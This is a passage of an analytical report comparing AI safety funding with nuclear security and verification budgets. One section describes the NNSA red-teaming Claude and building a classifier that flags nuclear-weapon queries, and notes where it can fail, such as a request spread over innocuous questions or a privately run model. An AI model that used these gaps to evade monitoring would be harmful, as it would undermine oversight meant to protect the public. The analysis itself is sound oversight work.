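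Two smaller corrections roughly cancel out. About 86% of SFF's 2025 money went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, so about $5 million of SFF's entry in Manifund's main table went to other causes. But the table omits the Future of Life Institute, which made $7 million in grants that year. About $500 million is therefore a fair estimate of AI safety philanthropy in 2025.

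The $1.85 billion figure for 2026 is less certain, though its largest component, Coefficient's $1 billion, looks sound as a measure of AI commitments and may not include other catastrophic risks. Coefficient said in September that it was on track to commit more than $1 billion to AI work alone, and it separately reported at least another $150 million for biosecurity. In August it committed $352 million to AI, about as much as in all of 2025.

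However, much of the money Coefficient commits in 2026 will pay for work in later years. Coefficient describes a grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, that covers two years, and a $68 million renewal for Epoch AI that covers three. Under the method AI Impacts used for the first estimates, this money would count toward the years in which the recipients spend it.

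Several other 2026 entries are plans or guesses:

- The OpenAI Foundation is down for $250 million. In June it was finalizing more than $130 million in "AI resilience" grants, a program that also covers biological defenses, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. By November it had not published a list of them.
- Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page that it has since taken down.
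- Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, plans to give up to $100 million, but that includes its work on animal welfare and democracy.
- The Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors, had raised over $60 million of a planned $100 million by August.

Manifund has already revised such entries heavily. In July, it estimated that Longview would give $350 million in 2026 and SFF $30 million. By November, it had changed those estimates to $200 million and $64 million. But even if the four funders in the list gave nothing, the 2026 total would still be about $1.2 billion, more than twice the 2025 figure.

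Regranting also inflates the totals, because the same dollar can be counted once when a foundation gives it to an intermediary and again when the intermediary passes it on. In 2025 Coefficient gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organization that is on course to make about $11 million in grants in 2026. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a pooled fund, makes some of its grants through Manifund. The effect is small, though. Removing BlueDot, Manifund and Lightcone Commons (a new platform that distributes several donors' money) from the 2026 table would lower the total by $64 million, or 3.5%.

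A list of individual grants would avoid many of these problems, and Manifund has started one. The database tracked $2.8 billion in AI safety funding when Manifund launched it in *Announcing Trace*, and $3.5 billion by November 1. It isn't yet a better source for yearly totals. Manifund warns that AI assigns most of the labels separating AI safety from other causes, and that the totals for funders that publish nothing are guesses. The database also itemizes only 9% of the money it attributes to the Tactical Opportunities Fund.

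### From donor to grantee

Most of Coefficient's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient's program staff find and investigate projects and recommend grants. They respond to some applications, renew grants to groups that have done well, and increasingly decide what kind of organization is missing and recruit someone to found it. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruitment post for Coefficient's AI teams, says a new grantmaker can expect to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million.

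The $160 million grant to Resolution, a new research organization led by Geoffrey Irving, is Coefficient's largest for AI safety and exceeds McAleese's estimate for the whole field in 2024. Resolution will use mathematical theory and experiments to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is the base grant and the other $52 million depends on its hiring and its need for computing power. Resolution will pass a small part of the base grant on to other researchers. The grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation.

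SFF instead hires part-time recommenders, twelve of them in 2026, who evaluate applications and advise its donors. Its main round that year produced recommendations for 115 grants worth $63 million, well above the $14 million to $28 million estimated in advance. Tallinn is funding $34 million of that, and Moskovitz, who joined as a second donor, is funding $29 million. About 40 other people each have $400,000 to $500,000 to make faster grants between rounds.

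Donors can also give through membership organizations. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants totaling about $1.2 million, none of which appears in Manifund's table. The largest was $500,000 to the research nonprofit FAR.AI to test whether AI models manipulate their users. Of that, $400,000 came from a Founders Pledge fund and $100,000 from the group's members.

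The smallest grants often come through regrantors, individuals who receive a budget from donors and choose projects on their own. Manifund's regrantors have made 331 grants totaling $5.1 million, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. In August 2023, four of them gave $143,000 to start a research group called Timaeus, which later merged with Resolution. Manifund calculates in its fundraising appeal *Regranting in 2026* (2026) that if the grant had been an investment, it would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the program's budget to date.

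The calculation treats Coefficient's later decision to fund Resolution as proof that the early work was valuable. If that is a good measure of value, one success has made up for all the failures. But Resolution has only just received its grant, and nobody yet knows how much its research will reduce the danger from AI. There is better support for the more modest claim that a small grant can keep a group running until a large funder notices it.

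Muehlhauser argues that the field lacks grantmakers more than money, and that with one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars go unspent for another year. A commenter who had been an SFF recommender found this hard to believe, because SFF's part-time recommenders direct millions of dollars after a month or two of work, and the commenter could immediately name five organizations able to use another $10 million each. Muehlhauser replied that some such groups want money from other donors, some could use more but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard, and some are waiting for a grantmaker to review them. Recruiting founders for new organizations also takes much more time per dollar than reviewing applications.

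Both positions fit the facts, because Coefficient can have more money than its staff can place while its grantees still lack funds. This matters for measuring how neglected AI safety is, since the money donors have available is a poor guide to what researchers receive.

### Dependence on one funder

Coefficient supplied 72% of the 2025 total in Manifund's table, or 69% using Coefficient's own figure for AI. The next largest funder, Longview, supplied 11%. The MacArthur Foundation provided between a third and a half of private nuclear security funding before it left the field. AI safety therefore depends more on its largest funder than nuclear philanthropy did on MacArthur.

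Coefficient Giving also directs other donors' money, so Tuna and Moskovitz's share of AI safety funding is smaller than Coefficient's. Coefficient directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* attributes more than $200 million of that to donors other than Good Ventures, the couple's foundation. If the same split of roughly four to one applied to AI, the couple's money would be about 55% of the field's total. Coefficient does not publish the split for AI, which could be quite different.

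If Manifund's expectations for 2026 are right, Coefficient's share will fall to 54% even though its giving will more than double, mainly because the OpenAI Foundation and Longview plan to give much more. Funding is also somewhat less diverse than it appears, because some funds share donors. Moskovitz is paying for almost half of SFF's main round and has pledged about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, and Tallinn is also backing both.

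Funders that existed by 2019 provided about 95% of the 2025 total. This is some evidence against the claim that money follows novelty, because newer organizations should have had a larger share if publicity about AI were drawing in many new donors. The evidence is imperfect, since Coefficient and Longview also advise donors who may be new to the field, and long-standing donors can respond to publicity too. Coefficient, however, gives other reasons for its expansion. It says many experts now expect transformative AI sooner, and it wants organizations to be ready for a possible wave of new donations. The older funders' share would fall to about 74% in 2026.

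New donors have not always arrived when people expected them. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now* (2024), Benjamin Todd observed that organizations often got 80% of their money from one donor, and he mentioned the Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, as a source of larger grants. The fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund reports that the money seems not to have materialized and that the promise is no longer on the fund's website.

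Some grantees have reduced their risk by attracting several funders. FAR.AI secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five principal supporters, including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF, but doesn't give their shares, so one of them could still be paying for most of FAR.AI's work. Resolution, by contrast, is starting with Coefficient as its only funder and hopes to attract others once it has results to show.

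### What companies spend on their own safety work

The best-known estimate of companies' own safety spending is McAleese's, which puts the total at about $32 million a year for DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. McAleese guessed the size of each safety team and multiplied it by about twice the typical salary, to cover benefits, offices, computing and other costs. For Anthropic, which had 164 employees at the time, that meant 10 to 40 people at $600,000 each. McAleese thought the total was probably too low because companies spend much more on computing than nonprofits do. Anthropic has since grown so much that the estimate is of little use for 2026.

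AI companies have published little about how much they spend on safety. Anthropic has said that safety receives about 6% of its research computing, but it gave no dollar amount. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it invests "heavily" in safety research, but it doesn't give a sum. Promises of resources are also weak evidence of spending. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI, and it disbanded the team within a year.

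Even an accurate figure for company safety spending would not be comparable with the grants, because researchers cost much more at companies. AI Impacts noticed the problem in 2016, when several researchers left nonprofits and universities for DeepMind and OpenAI. Such a move could increase a researcher's measured cost about tenfold. If ten people who each cost a nonprofit $60,000 join a company that spends $600,000 on each of them, recorded safety spending rises from $600,000 to $6 million, although the same people are doing the work. They may achieve more with the company's computing power and unreleased models, but probably not ten times as much.

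Adding the two figures could also count some money twice. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the UK government's Alignment Project for outside research. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs a fund that awarded more than $5 million to 11 recipients in one round, according to the forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Such gifts count as AI safety funding because independent researchers receive them, but a company could reasonably include them in its own safety budget too.

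## Nuclear verification bodies and AI safety institutes

Private donors give AI safety more than ten times what they give to nuclear risk reduction, but governments spend far more on checking nuclear programs than on checking AI models. The IAEA has about €171 million for verification in 2026, and the CTBTO, the test-ban treaty organization, runs a worldwide network of sensors to detect nuclear explosions. Britain's AI Security Institute began the 2026/27 financial year with £60 million, and its American counterpart has about $10 million.

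### Counting nuclear material

Nearly every country without nuclear weapons has agreed under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. Each government reports what it holds, and IAEA inspectors check those reports against the operator's records and their own measurements. They weigh containers, take samples, attach seals and leave cameras running between visits. Safeguards apply at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. The five nuclear-armed states that the treaty recognizes accept inspections only at civilian sites they offer.

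Nuclear material accounting resembles a stock check. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 100 and ships out 90. It should then hold 510. If inspectors find 507, 3 kilograms are unaccounted for. That is less than the 8 kilograms of plutonium the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb. A measurement error of 1% would be about 5 kilograms at this plant, so the gap could be due to theft, error or both. Seals and camera footage help inspectors determine which. More precise instruments and more frequent visits reduce the uncertainty but cost money.

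### Zero nominal growth at the IAEA

IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) puts the regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million, the same cash figure as in 2025. Members' dues were based on a slightly smaller total, about €439 million. Verification is the largest program, at €171.4 million. Nuclear safety and security together get €42.8 million, but part of that goes to preventing reactor accidents rather than protecting material from theft and sabotage.

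The agency's staff had proposed zero real growth, which meant raising the budget by 3.8% a year to keep up with prices. Member states chose zero nominal growth instead, which the agency says amounts to a reduction of €51.0 million over two years. A 3.8% increase would have brought the budget to €458.9 million in 2026, €16.8 million more than members agreed to pay. A second increase would have brought it to €476.3 million in 2027, €34.2 million more than they agreed to pay. The gap is about twice as large in 2027 because it reflects two missed increases.

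The agency found savings of €4.4 million for the same two years, less than a tenth of the gap. If verification costs rise at the assumed rate, the program would need about €185 million in 2027 to do the same work as in 2025, but it will have €171.4 million. The agency also applies safeguards to more material and more facilities than ever before, and it expects both to increase as countries build reactors.

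Voluntary contributions are supposed to cover what the regular budget does not. For 2026, the agency lists €159.4 million of operating activities without regular funding, equal to more than a third of its regular operating budget. It also lists €28.2 million of capital spending without regular funding. The agency still has to find donors for these planned amounts, so adding them to the regular budget would overstate the money it has.

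Reliance on donors is a particular problem for nuclear security. In the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026), delivered to the IAEA's budget committee in May, member governments called nuclear security work "overly reliant on extra-budgetary funding." Safeguards have a stronger claim on regular funds because the agency is legally obliged to carry out its safeguards agreements, while governments can reduce their voluntary contributions for border detectors without breaking any commitment.

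The same statement describes repeated zero nominal growth as a cut in real terms that the agency can't sustain without affecting its work. The EU nevertheless supported the frozen budget for 2027 "in the spirit of consensus." When members set a budget by consensus, the total tends to be close to what the most reluctant large contributors will accept, even if most members would pay more.

Members made an exception to the freeze by approving a revised budget for 2023 to offset part of that period's high inflation. But the agency also ran short of cash that year, and late payments have remained a concern since. It has proposed enlarging its cash reserve to one-twelfth of the regular budget, about €37 million. That would cover one month of spending if dues arrived late, but it would not fund more inspections.

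### Listening for nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. It has 187 signatories but is not in force, because 44 named states must all ratify it first and several, including the United States and China, have not. Its permanent organization therefore does not legally exist yet. In the meantime, a preparatory commission, commonly called the CTBTO, builds and runs the monitoring system.

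The system combines four kinds of sensor. Seismic stations record ground vibrations, hydroacoustic stations pick up sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations detect very low-frequency sound in the air. Together they can locate an explosion, but a large chemical blast may look similar to a small nuclear one. Radionuclide stations help tell them apart by collecting radioactive particles, and some also detect radioactive gases that leak from underground tests. Analysts in Vienna process the data and send the results to member states, which draw their own conclusions.

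The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization's (CTBTO) *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes a planned network of 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. By the end of 2025, the organization had certified 293 stations, or 91%, and installed eight more. Its budget has been roughly $130 million a year, split between dollars and euros, and in late 2025 its members agreed to keep it flat in nominal terms for 2026 and 2027.

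The freeze affects the CTBTO differently than the IAEA. IAEA inspectors' salaries rise every year, so a flat safeguards budget soon pays for less work. A sensor network can run for a while on old equipment, and the CTBTO has kept its budget down by extending the life of major components and postponing their replacement. It now says it cannot keep running equipment past its useful life. More than 130 stations needed maintenance or technical support in 2025. The number of certified stations may therefore stay high for years after funding has become inadequate.

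Some governments also pay late or not at all. In the *EU Statement on the occasion of the sixty-sixth session* (June 2026), EU governments urged every signatory to pay its arrears, asked the CTBTO's staff to keep sharing their contingency plans, and said the freeze could harm the upkeep of the network. Members had not yet agreed on an updated budget for 2027. The EU has made more than €36 million in voluntary contributions since 2006, but that averages only about €2 million a year, too little to cover a large unpaid bill.

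### What AI safety institutes have to spend

The British institute has the clearest public budget. DSIT (2025), the UK science department's research spending plan, allotted it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years to "maintain current operations." DSIT (2026) describes the £60 million for 2026/27 as a cut of £9 million, or 13%, which suggests that the final budget for 2025/26 was £69 million.

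Britain had planned no nominal growth for an institute that was only two years old. With inflation of 3% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy about 23% less than £69 million did in 2025/26. The institute was given a falling real-terms budget even though AI was receiving enormous attention in 2025, which suggests that governments do not automatically fund whatever is new.

The plan to keep the institute's budget flat in cash terms lasted a year. On October 24, 2026, the government promised the institute an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That equals half of the £240 million planned for the four years to 2029/30. The announcement did not specify which years the money would cover. The budget would rise to £100 million a year if the money were spread over the three financial years from 2027/28, or to £90 million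 a year if it were spread over four years, including the current one.

The increase followed security incidents involving models from OpenAI and Anthropic during testing, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the increase to concern about them. The timing is consistent with a response to either headlines or evidence, since incidents during testing are a reason to think the danger is greater than officials had assumed.

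The same package includes £165 million for biosecurity, which does not count as AI safety funding. £100 million of this is for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the laboratory up to £200 million in credits for their models, though the companies set the price of those credits, as NVIDIA did for its computing time.

The American center has much less money and has had a more turbulent year. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation under President Trump, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The latest name matches a September executive order directing federal agencies to use "superintelligence" instead of "AI" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

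Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center for FY2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In June the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would authorize $20 million a year from FY2027 through FY2032. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, said that was not enough and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the center would need. The DNN account received about 237 times as much as the center in FY2026.

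The US center for AI safety has had problems with leadership as well as money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, reports that the center's director was hired and fired within days in April and that his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute has been filling in. The center also stopped publishing its assessments, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

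White House officials have gained influence over the center. The administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. Critics fear that political appointees will soften findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and money. Both could happen, but more money would be of limited use to outsiders if the results stayed secret.

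The European Union's AI Office is harder to fit into a budget comparison. It enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models, but it also promotes AI research and adoption. In 2025 it had more than 125 staff, and only one of its units focused on safety. Counting the whole office as AI safety would exaggerate the EU's effort. Canada's institute is much smaller and easier to count. In its 2024 budget, Canada promised the institute C$50 million over five years, or roughly US$7 million a year.

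### The budgets in dollars

The table converts pounds at $1.34, the rate implied by Hürriyet Daily News on October 25, 2026, and euros at $1.17, roughly the rate at the end of 2025. A 5% change in the euro would move the IAEA's verification figure by about $10 million.

| Body and year | Budget (millions of US dollars) | What it covers | Basis for access |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA verification, 2026 | 201 | More than 1,300 facilities and other locations | Binding safeguards agreements with states |
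| IAEA safety and security, 2026 | 50 | Standards, training and advisory visits | Mostly states' invitations |
| CTBTO, 2026 | About 130 | 293 certified stations out of 321 planned | Cooperation of host states; treaty not in force |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026/27 | 80, before the October increase | Leading models, often before release | Companies' consent |
| US center (CAISSI), FY2026 | Up to 10 | Models that companies agree to share | Companies' consent |
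| EU AI Office, 2026 | No separate safety figure | General-purpose models on the EU market | AI Act |

The IAEA's verification budget is about two and a half times the British institute's and 20 times the American center's. If Britain spreads its extra money over three years, the first ratio will fall to about 1.5 to 1. Staff numbers would be a less reliable comparison, because many of the IAEA's roughly 2,500 employees work on reactors, medicine or agriculture, and the AI Office's total also includes people who don't work on safety.

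Comparing the budgets per site or per model would also mislead. The IAEA's verification budget averages about $155,000 per location, but a large enrichment plant needs far more attention than a storage site with a little uranium. An AI institute may have to retest a model whenever the company updates it, and the number of models the institute examines depends partly on what companies are willing to share.

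### Treaty rights and company consent

IAEA inspectors have a legal right to enter the places covered by a safeguards agreement. A government can still obstruct them, as North Korea did when it expelled inspectors in 2009. But refusal is a warning sign, and the agency's board can report a violation to the UN Security Council. An AI company that declines a voluntary test has broken no such obligation and may have ordinary commercial reasons for declining.

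In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the "lack of statutory powers for model access" among ten gaps in the country's rules. Other gaps include the absence of independent verification of companies' safety claims, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop dangerous activity. The AI Security Institute is described as a research organization within a government department on its website, which also carries de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), and it is not an inspectorate.

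There is a reasonable case for not turning AI safety institutes into regulators. Companies may show researchers an unreleased model and discuss its faults openly, but they would send lawyers to meet a regulator. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. The institute's access depends on good relations with companies whose products it may have to criticize.

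This arrangement is weak because companies are most likely to withhold consent when testing matters most. A company has little reason to refuse a test it expects to pass, but much more reason to limit access if the results could delay an expensive launch or reveal a danger that competitors have avoided. A legal right of access would matter in those few cases, even if companies cooperated willingly the rest of the time.

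The European Union has gone further than Britain or the United States in regulating AI models. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them itself and require access to them, including their source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Of the AI bodies, the Commission's AI Office therefore has the powers most like those of a nuclear inspectorate, though it needs enough technical staff to use them.

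Even with full access, AI testers have no measure comparable to the mass of nuclear material. Plutonium lasts for thousands of years, and inspectors can weigh it, seal it and later check whether it is still there. The nearest equivalent in the AI Act is the amount of computing used to train a model. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, but a model trained with less may be more dangerous if its developers trained it more efficiently or removed its safeguards. Copies of a model can also run in many places at once, so there is no single object to seal.

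Tests of a model's behavior cover only a sample of what it might do. If evaluators try 1,000 requests and see no dangerous answer, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, using the usual 95% confidence bound and assuming that the requests are typical of real use. At a million requests a day, that could mean up to about 3,000 dangerous answers. Nuclear safeguards have a similar limit, because accounting for declared plutonium cannot rule out a secret stock elsewhere. But inspectors know how much material a bomb requires, so they know how small a discrepancy they need to detect. AI evaluators have no agreed threshold of that kind, so it is much harder to calculate how large an AI safety institute's budget should be.

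## Nuclear laboratories taking on AI work

AI evaluators have no general measure of how dangerous a model is, but nuclear weapons experts know which answers would help someone build a bomb. Many of these experts work at the three NNSA laboratories that design American warheads. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the nuclear explosives, and Sandia engineers most of the other components. The NNSA now tests AI models for dangerous knowledge and uses AI in its own work.

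### Why the weapons laboratories

Only someone who knows the right answer can tell whether a chatbot's answer about nuclear weapon design is dangerous or merely wrong. Much of that knowledge is classified, so a company checking its own model would need staff with security clearances, a secure place to run the model, and classified information to compare its answers with. The laboratories already have all three. Anthropic says it turned to the NNSA in April 2024 because nuclear information is sensitive.

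The laboratories also have very large computers, which they use to simulate warheads instead of setting off test explosions. The largest, El Capitan, has a peak speed of 1.8 quintillion calculations a second, according to NNSA head Brandon Williams in *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams* (2026). Such computers matter more for using AI than for testing it, because testing mainly requires a secure system that can run a company's model.

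Budget documents use the term "AI" for at least three kinds of work: finding foreign weapons programs, speeding up science and warhead design, and checking what information about nuclear weapons AI models contain. Only the last is AI safety work.

### AI as a detection tool

The NNSA's nonproliferation researchers use AI to search for signs of foreign weapons work. The Department of Energy plans to organize the large amounts of data they have collected so that the laboratories can train models on it. It also wants to use AI to speed up the analysis of possible nuclear tests, including small underground ones. The department is adding machine learning to equipment that detects smuggled material.

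The department gives neither a start date nor a separate budget for this work. Most of it falls within the $819 million requested for nonproliferation research and development in FY2027. Funding for the part of that program that looks for foreign weapons work would fall by 1%, so AI is probably competing with other detection methods for the same money. All of this counts as nuclear spending because the purpose is still to find nuclear weapons programs.

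The FY2026 and FY2027 budget justifications also mention AI as a technology to protect. NNSA staff help design export controls on semiconductors and try to keep American AI technology from foreign competitors. This work applies ordinary export controls to a new product and does not involve testing AI models.

### Testing what models know

In March 2024, the Department of Energy requested $153.2 million in its *FY 2025 Congressional Justification* for Nuclear Threat Science, the subprogram that studies improvised and stolen bombs. That was $12.2 million more than in FY2023. The department attributed the whole increase to red-teaming large language models, or trying to draw harmful answers out of them. It wanted to know how such models could help a terrorist group or a country with a young weapons program. It also planned to develop a repeatable method that regulators could use to compare models,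 and to buy classified cloud computing for the tests.

The work began before that money was available. In May 2024, two senior NNSA officials told the Senate that the agency was already red-teaming AI models (Hruby and Adams 2024), so earlier appropriations must have paid for the first tests.

Nuclear Threat Science received $148.0 million in FY2025, $5.2 million less than requested, and the same amount in FY2026. If the NNSA put the entire increase since FY2023 into AI testing, that work gained $7.0 million a year, a substantial addition to the $10 million or less that Congress gave the US AI center for FY2026. Federal spending on AI testing is therefore higher than the center's budget alone. But the testing money is already part of the DNN account, so it should be counted in either the nuclear security total or the AI safety total, not both.

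The testing also continued under a new president. The Biden administration had linked it to an executive order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025, but the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025) still listed evaluating advanced models' nuclear knowledge among its priorities. For FY2027, the department wants $200.1 million for Nuclear Threat Science, an increase of 35%. The money would fund research on how AI tools, combined with openly available software, could strengthen an adversary, as well as other work such as security assessments of new reactors and experiments on bomb materials. The department does not publish AI's share.

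Other agencies share the work through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) task force, which was formed on November 20, 2024. The US AI center chairs it. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories among the first members but gives no budget. Members contribute their own experts and equipment. More than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026. According to NIST (2026), the center's agreements with AI developers allow tests in classified settings, and developers often supply models with some or all of their safeguards removed. This lets testers obtain information that the safeguards would block for ordinary users.

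### The nuclear-query classifier

The NNSA's red-teaming of Anthropic's Claude models led to a monitoring tool, which Anthropic announced in August 2025. The tool is a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories. It has to distinguish people seeking help with a nuclear weapon from those asking about reactors, medicine or nuclear policy.

After a year of testing Claude in a secure environment, NNSA staff wrote a list of warning signs that they could share outside the classified system. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier. The NNSA couldn't reveal its secrets and Anthropic wanted to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts, which Anthropic generated from examples the NNSA supplied. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300. The NNSA then checked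 whether the classifier's scores matched the intended labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Its only errors were the 5.2% of harmful prompts that it missed, and these made up 3.8% of all the test prompts, which implies that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful. With 300 prompts, that would be about 219 harmful ones, of which the classifier missed about 11, and 81 harmless ones.

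Overall accuracy depends heavily on that mix. If only a tenth of the prompts had been harmful, the same classifier would have scored 99.5% while still missing one harmful prompt in twenty. The detection rate is more informative than the 96% accuracy reported in headlines.

The classifier also raised no false alarms on 81 harmless prompts, but with a sample that small, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3.6% at 95% confidence. If the rate were 1% and 100 of every million nuclear conversations were dangerous, the classifier would catch about 95 of those and wrongly flag about 10,000 others. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged conversations would then be dangerous.

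Anthropic found false alarms after it began running the classifier on a portion of Claude's traffic. The classifier flagged some conversations that were only about news from the Middle East involving nuclear weapons. A second step, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red team, whose members did not know it was running. This is a better test than the invented prompts, but Anthropic gives no detection rate for it.

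Both the classifier and the test prompts drew on the NNSA's guidance, so a high score shows that the classifier learned what the agency was looking for. The classifier could still miss requests that the warning signs don't cover, or someone who spread a project over many innocent-looking questions. Anthropic does not say whether it kept the prompts used for the final scores out of the earlier rounds of refinement.

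The classifier monitors only Claude. Anthropic offered to share its approach with other companies, but nobody can monitor a downloaded model that a user runs privately. For those models, the government can only test how much dangerous knowledge is already available. Neither Anthropic nor the NNSA has published the classifier's cost.

### Weapons design and general science

The largest sums go to using AI. On November 24, 2025, President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, a national effort to speed up scientific discovery with AI. A week later the NNSA asked outside organizations how they could help. The agency's interests included developing models, running them in classified environments and preparing data for training (Exchange Monitor, *Morning Briefing*, 2025).

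The NNSA is seeking $910 million for its weapons computing program in FY2027. Williams says the agency will use its computers for the Genesis Mission and to speed up the discovery and manufacture of new materials and weapons designs. The money is part of Weapons Activities and also covers the supercomputers and conventional simulations, so only part of it is for AI.

According to the White House's *Department of Energy*, a chapter of the president's budget, the Energy Department's $1.2 billion AI commitment for FY2027 would support seven AI supercomputers at the Argonne and Oak Ridge laboratories. Both laboratories mainly do civilian science. The administration wants to take the money from funds that a 2021 infrastructure law provided for other energy projects. The amount equals half of the Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation (DNN) request, but it would not come from that account or pay for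 AI safety.

Anthropic says it has made Claude available to 10,000 scientists at Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory. The NNSA thus tests the models of a company that supplies one of its own laboratories. Daily use may help staff understand the models, but it also gives the agency a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

These partnerships also create security work. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* warns that sensitive data will pass through more organizations, some with weaker protection, giving attackers more ways in. The NNSA requested $935 million for information technology and cybersecurity in FY2027, up 36%, though that also covers cloud services, classified networks and AI tools.

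### Whether AI work has displaced nuclear security

If much nuclear security money had gone to AI testing, funding for Nuclear Threat Science would probably have grown while funding for neighboring programs shrank. The table shows the budget lines where such a shift would most likely appear.

| Millions of dollars | FY2025 enacted | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Threat Science, which leads AI testing | 148.0 | 148.0 | 200.1 |
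| Nuclear Emergency Support Team | 281.7 | 268.0 | 321.4 |
| Nuclear forensics operations | 62.9 | 62.9 | 83.3 |
| Emergency management | 23.8 | 33.1 | 35.0 |
| Renovating counterterrorism facilities | 0 | 5.0 | 26.5 |
| Global Material Security | 492.0 | 525.3 | 390.6 |

The emergency team's funding fell by $13.7 million in FY2026, and the team put off some training that year. AI testing is unlikely to have caused the cut, because funding for Nuclear Threat Science did not increase. Funding for emergency management and building renovation rose by a combined $14.3 million, slightly more than the team lost.

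The FY2027 request looks more like a shift, since it would cut Global Material Security while increasing Nuclear Threat Science by $52.1 million. But even if all of that increase went to AI, it would equal only 39% of the cut. Forensics and the emergency team would also grow, in line with the request's broader emphasis on domestic response.

The best evidence that AI work has displaced nuclear work comes from a single subprogram, Nuclear Threat Science. Its budget fell about 4% between FY2023 and FY2026, from $145 million to $139 million in 2024 dollars, while it took on AI testing. Unless the subprogram became more efficient or received help from another budget, some of its older work must have received less money. The FY2027 request would more than reverse the decline if Congress approves it.

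The laboratories could also have enough money but too few qualified people. The Energy Department acknowledges that few laboratory staff now have hands-on experience of developing and testing nuclear weapons, and it runs a separate program to rebuild that expertise. Congress raised the program's funding from $125 million in FY2025 to $162 million in FY2026. AI testing requires some of the same knowledge, so weapons experts who spend time testing chatbots have less time to assess foreign bomb designs. The two tasks overlap, however, because assessing the terrorist threat includes knowing what a terrorist could learn from a model.

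Published staffing figures are too broad to show whether experts have changed jobs. The NNSA's contractors employ about 60,000 people, so 100 specialists moving to AI would be less than 0.2% of the workforce. Williams told Congress that the agency struggles to recruit and keep federal staff because private employers compete for them, and that 16.6% of these staff will be eligible to retire by the end of FY2026. He did not say how many had left for AI companies.

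The supply of new experts may shrink for reasons unrelated to AI. For FY2027, the NNSA requested nothing for the academic programs in its weapons budget, down from $100 million the year before, and it projects $26 million for FY2028.

These records do not show whether AI work has taken people away from nuclear security. Answering that would require figures on how specialists with security clearances divided their time before and after the model tests began in 2024.

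## Does the money follow estimated risk?

Governments spend about $3 billion a year on nuclear security and nonproliferation, and private donors give AI safety about $500 million. Forecasters disagree about whether nuclear weapons or AI is more likely to cause a catastrophe, so it is unclear whether this split matches the risks.

### Estimates of the two dangers

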